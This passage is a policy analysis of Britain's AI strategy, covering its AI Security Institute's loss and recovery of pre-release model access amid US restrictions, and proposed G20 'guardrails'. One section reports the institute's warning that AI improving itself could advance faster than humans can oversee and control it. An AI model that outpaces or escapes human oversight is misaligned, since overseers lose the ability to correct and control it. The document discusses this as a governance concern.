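Kendall proposed that the government do more to back British AI companies and work more closely with other middle powers, including on standards for how people use AI. She insisted this wouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. She also rejected calls to pause AI development, which she described as "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

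The plan mixes arguments for leverage and independence, which require different kinds of company. A British firm that could keep hospital software running after a foreign cut-off would give the country some independence, even if it had no customers abroad. A firm would give Britain leverage only if foreigners needed its product and had trouble replacing it. The Dutch company ASML meets that test because nobody else makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

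### Money for companies and chips

The government backs British companies mainly through Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund launched in April 2026. Its first two direct investments were in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver. It also offers companies free computing time on Britain's largest supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff. When Kendall spoke, several companies had joined the supercomputer scheme and thirty more were in the pipeline. The Ministry of Defence had also reserved £400 million for British innovation, including AI, so the state could be a customer as well as an investor.

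A minister told the House of Lords in June that the government was putting another £1.1 billion into an AI hardware plan. Kendall had justified the plan by pointing out that the market for AI chips could reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, so a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion. The fund and the hardware plan together come to £1.6 billion, or about $2.1 billion, which is less than Nvidia takes in over two days.

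Kendall expects different AI tasks to need different hardware, which would give specialist newcomers an opening. She wasn't proposing to match Nvidia. Her best example of British success was Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone. Arm shows that Britain can produce something the world relies on but may not keep control of it, since Japan's SoftBank owns most of the company. A 5% share of the chip market would bring jobs and tax revenue but little leverage if customers could easily buy other chips.

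Free supercomputer time has a similar limit. It helps start-ups grow, but the machines rely largely on American chips, and in 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he disliked.

### AISI's agreements abroad

Kendall's plan for middle powers depends more on AISI. She told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Some of the existing partnerships have little to do with AI safety. Her example of cooperation with Germany was a £6 million quantum project.

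The agreement with Australia, which AI minister Kanishka Narayan signed in Canberra on 25 May, is more relevant. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, AISI and its Australian counterpart will share research and information about what frontier models can do, develop best practice for testing them, and may exchange staff. Britain also chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together testing bodies from several major economies. Kendall promised to publish best practice on evaluating models at the network's July meeting.

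These agreements let AISI spread its methods, but they don't guarantee it access to models. The announced terms of the Australian pact don't entitle either institute to see an American model or oblige either country to help if the other loses access. Eighteen days after the signing, the US export order cut off Fable 5 in both countries. Whenever Britain loses access, it also has less to share with its partners.

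Middle powers would have more leverage if they acted together. Suppose Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and Australia all barred their public bodies from buying a model until one of their institutes had tested it, which is a stronger measure than anything Kendall proposed. A developer could ignore one of these countries much more easily than all six. But each government would risk delays in getting the best models, and probably a trade dispute with Washington.

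### How AISI lost access in September

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But he also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, and that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models from across the industry that represented jumps in ability (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI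 models*).

Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report. These are two of the subjects AISI studies most closely. Missing this model may therefore matter more than it would if AISI could test another with similar abilities.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the administration official described it as "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan,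 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

The request fits the review of up to 30 days in Trump's June executive order, during which AISI would have to wait. This needn't exclude AISI altogether, but it could leave very little time for British tests before a model's release, and none if the developer launched it the day after the American review ended.

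The official's stated reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is less dangerous once people have fixed them. But it doesn't explain why a British government laboratory was a greater risk than the private American organisations that received Mythos 5.1. The official also said the policy applied "because they're American companies", a reason based on ownership rather than danger.

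It is less clear why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 in particular. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit the model, which makes it sound like the company's own choice, but some British officials suspected that the US government had asked it to decline. Anthropic's announcement gives their suspicion some support, because it mentioned coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, two unnamed people had also told CNBC in August that the administration was deciding which organisations could use frontier models, though the White House called participation voluntary.

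### What ministers secured in October

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". That was the only model he named, and it belongs to Google, which the reported White House request didn't cover.

LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* called Narayan's announcement a reversal of a White House ban, while The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted him as saying the government had been working "to retain access". That wording let him claim a success without admitting that AISI had lost anything.

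| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its release | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's announcement | Confirmed |
| Anthropic left AISI out because Washington asked it to | Suspicions of unnamed British officials | Unconfirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models until a US review | Three unnamed sources, including an official from each government | Well supported, but only by unnamed sources |
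| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan's speech | Confirmed, but for only one named model |
| The White House dropped its request | Journalists' interpretation of the speech | Unconfirmed |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the British official's confirmation on 25 September and Narayan's speech, so the figure may reflect the gap between two announcements rather than the length of the interruption. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, and Narayan didn't say whether it had received the model by the time he spoke.

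He also didn't promise that the access would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What can Britain bargain with?

MPs had already warned about this weakness in July 2026, after the American export order. In *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said Britain risked being cut off from critical technologies "at whim". It also found that the government had "no coherent strategic framework" for using British science in diplomacy and made international agreements opportunistically. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, doubted that leverage would be enough to secure technological sovereignty.

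Few organisations can test AI models as well as AISI, and others need its results. Developers use its findings to fix weaknesses, and CEPA argues that governments, companies and researchers all depend on its evaluations. The US government benefits too, since AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI, and the two have tested a Chinese model together. A developer that satisfies AISI may also find it easier to reassure the Australian and Canadian governments, which already share research with AISI.

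But leverage also requires attaching conditions to the testing, which is much harder for Britain. It can hardly threaten to stop testing, because it would then know less about the dangers it faces. Hiding a serious weakness from a developer would also put British users at risk. AISI has already given away its testing software, and American companies can sell their models without AISI's approval.

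In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States controls the chokepoint. It has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, and in June it showed it could order one of them to cut off foreigners within hours. Britain's proposed inspection powers would help only if Washington allowed companies to comply. If British law required Anthropic to hand over a model and American law forbade it, the company would probably obey American law and, if necessary, leave the British market.

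The return of access in October might still be a sign that AISI's skills give Britain some influence. Narayan credited talks with the US government and AI companies, some held at a gathering of developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI's reputation probably made British requests more persuasive, but the talks also relied on Britain's old alliance with the US and a royal invitation. Access might also have returned simply because the American review had finished. A better test would be whether AISI regularly gets new models before allies without a comparable institute do.

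The committee wanted ministers to set realistic goals for the AI, quantum computing and space technology that Britain should control itself. It also asked for more late-stage investment and public contracts, because many promising companies move abroad to grow. Its complaint about strategy is fair, since Kendall promised to concentrate on a few strengths but named companies and programmes in many fields, from quantum computing to chips. But the committee's alternative could be far more expensive if it included a British frontier model.

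Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked whether Britain had "reliable, sovereign access" to frontier AI, according to the University of Oxford. Reliable access doesn't necessarily require a British model. An agreement with Washington could guarantee that AISI and essential public services keep access during a dispute. The agreement would cost less than building a frontier model, but a future president might not honour it.

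Since September Narayan has put more emphasis on independence. In his October speech he said he would not accept a future in which Britain depends on technologies "it cannot understand or control", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. On 2 December he argued that long-term safety required building AI in Britain instead of being "beholden to companies elsewhere", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. But in July he told MPs that Britain wasn't trying to spend huge sums on its own frontier language model. Unless that changes, AISI will keep testing mostly foreign systems.

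### AISI's warning to the prime minister

On 30 November Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and the government published the AISI letter that had prompted his warning. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, according to The Straits Times.

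This is a forecast rather than a test result. AISI has good measurements of some AI abilities, such as hacking, but no comparable measure of people's ability to control AI, so it can't calculate when AI's abilities will exceed that control. The directors' case rests partly on the lack of reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. This lack of evidence doesn't prove the techniques will fail, but it is a good reason to worry when a failure could be hard to reverse.

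The letter quickly prompted Burnham to create a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and to promise to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. So far, AISI has had its clearest political influence on the British government itself.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists:

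- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies.

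Human control may be the easiest guardrail to agree on. Xi has publicly called for it, and Bessent says Trump accepted a version of it for military decisions. But governments could endorse the principle without saying who must be able to stop which systems.

Independent checking would be much harder if AI starts to improve itself. That would happen inside companies before they release anything, so inspectors would need access to models that developers use only internally. AISI couldn't get access to Mythos 5.1 even after Anthropic had given it to outside customers.

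AISI's letter also suggests that testing standards can't make a dangerous model safe if the available safety techniques aren't good enough. With a common standard, testers in London and Tokyo could measure the same danger in the same way and compare their results, but they would still need better techniques to reduce it.

Trump is the most obvious political obstacle to the compact. At the United Nations in September, Burnham presented the British as "honest brokers" and called for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or weaken it. Trump might accept a voluntary text, since he has signed a largely voluntary accord with AI companies and agreed to an AI dialogue with China. But a voluntary compact would leave AISI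 as dependent on American permission as it was in September.

Britain may also struggle to look neutral because it relies on American models and has evaluated a Chinese one jointly with the US government. Four G20 members, China, Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, have signed up to China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, so they have another place to discuss shared standards.

Some of the doubts concern Burnham himself. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had taken so long to become concerned. The Week adds that, judging by his first four months in office, his timetable "could shift dramatically". Even if it doesn't, AI changes a lot in a year. If models' hacking ability kept improving at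 the rate AISI estimated in February, they would be completing hacking tasks more than five times as long by the summit. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act.

Ough thinks Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. Open-weight models would at least protect it from having its access suddenly cut off. But other countries can download the same models, so Britain would become indispensable only if it improved them in ways that others couldn't easily match.

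Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, would instead use access to British customers as leverage. He wants the government to consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Developers might leave a market of Britain's size rather than comply, but leaving would be harder if other G20 members set the same condition. To persuade those members, Burnham would need the kind of binding international agreement that Trump has already rejected.
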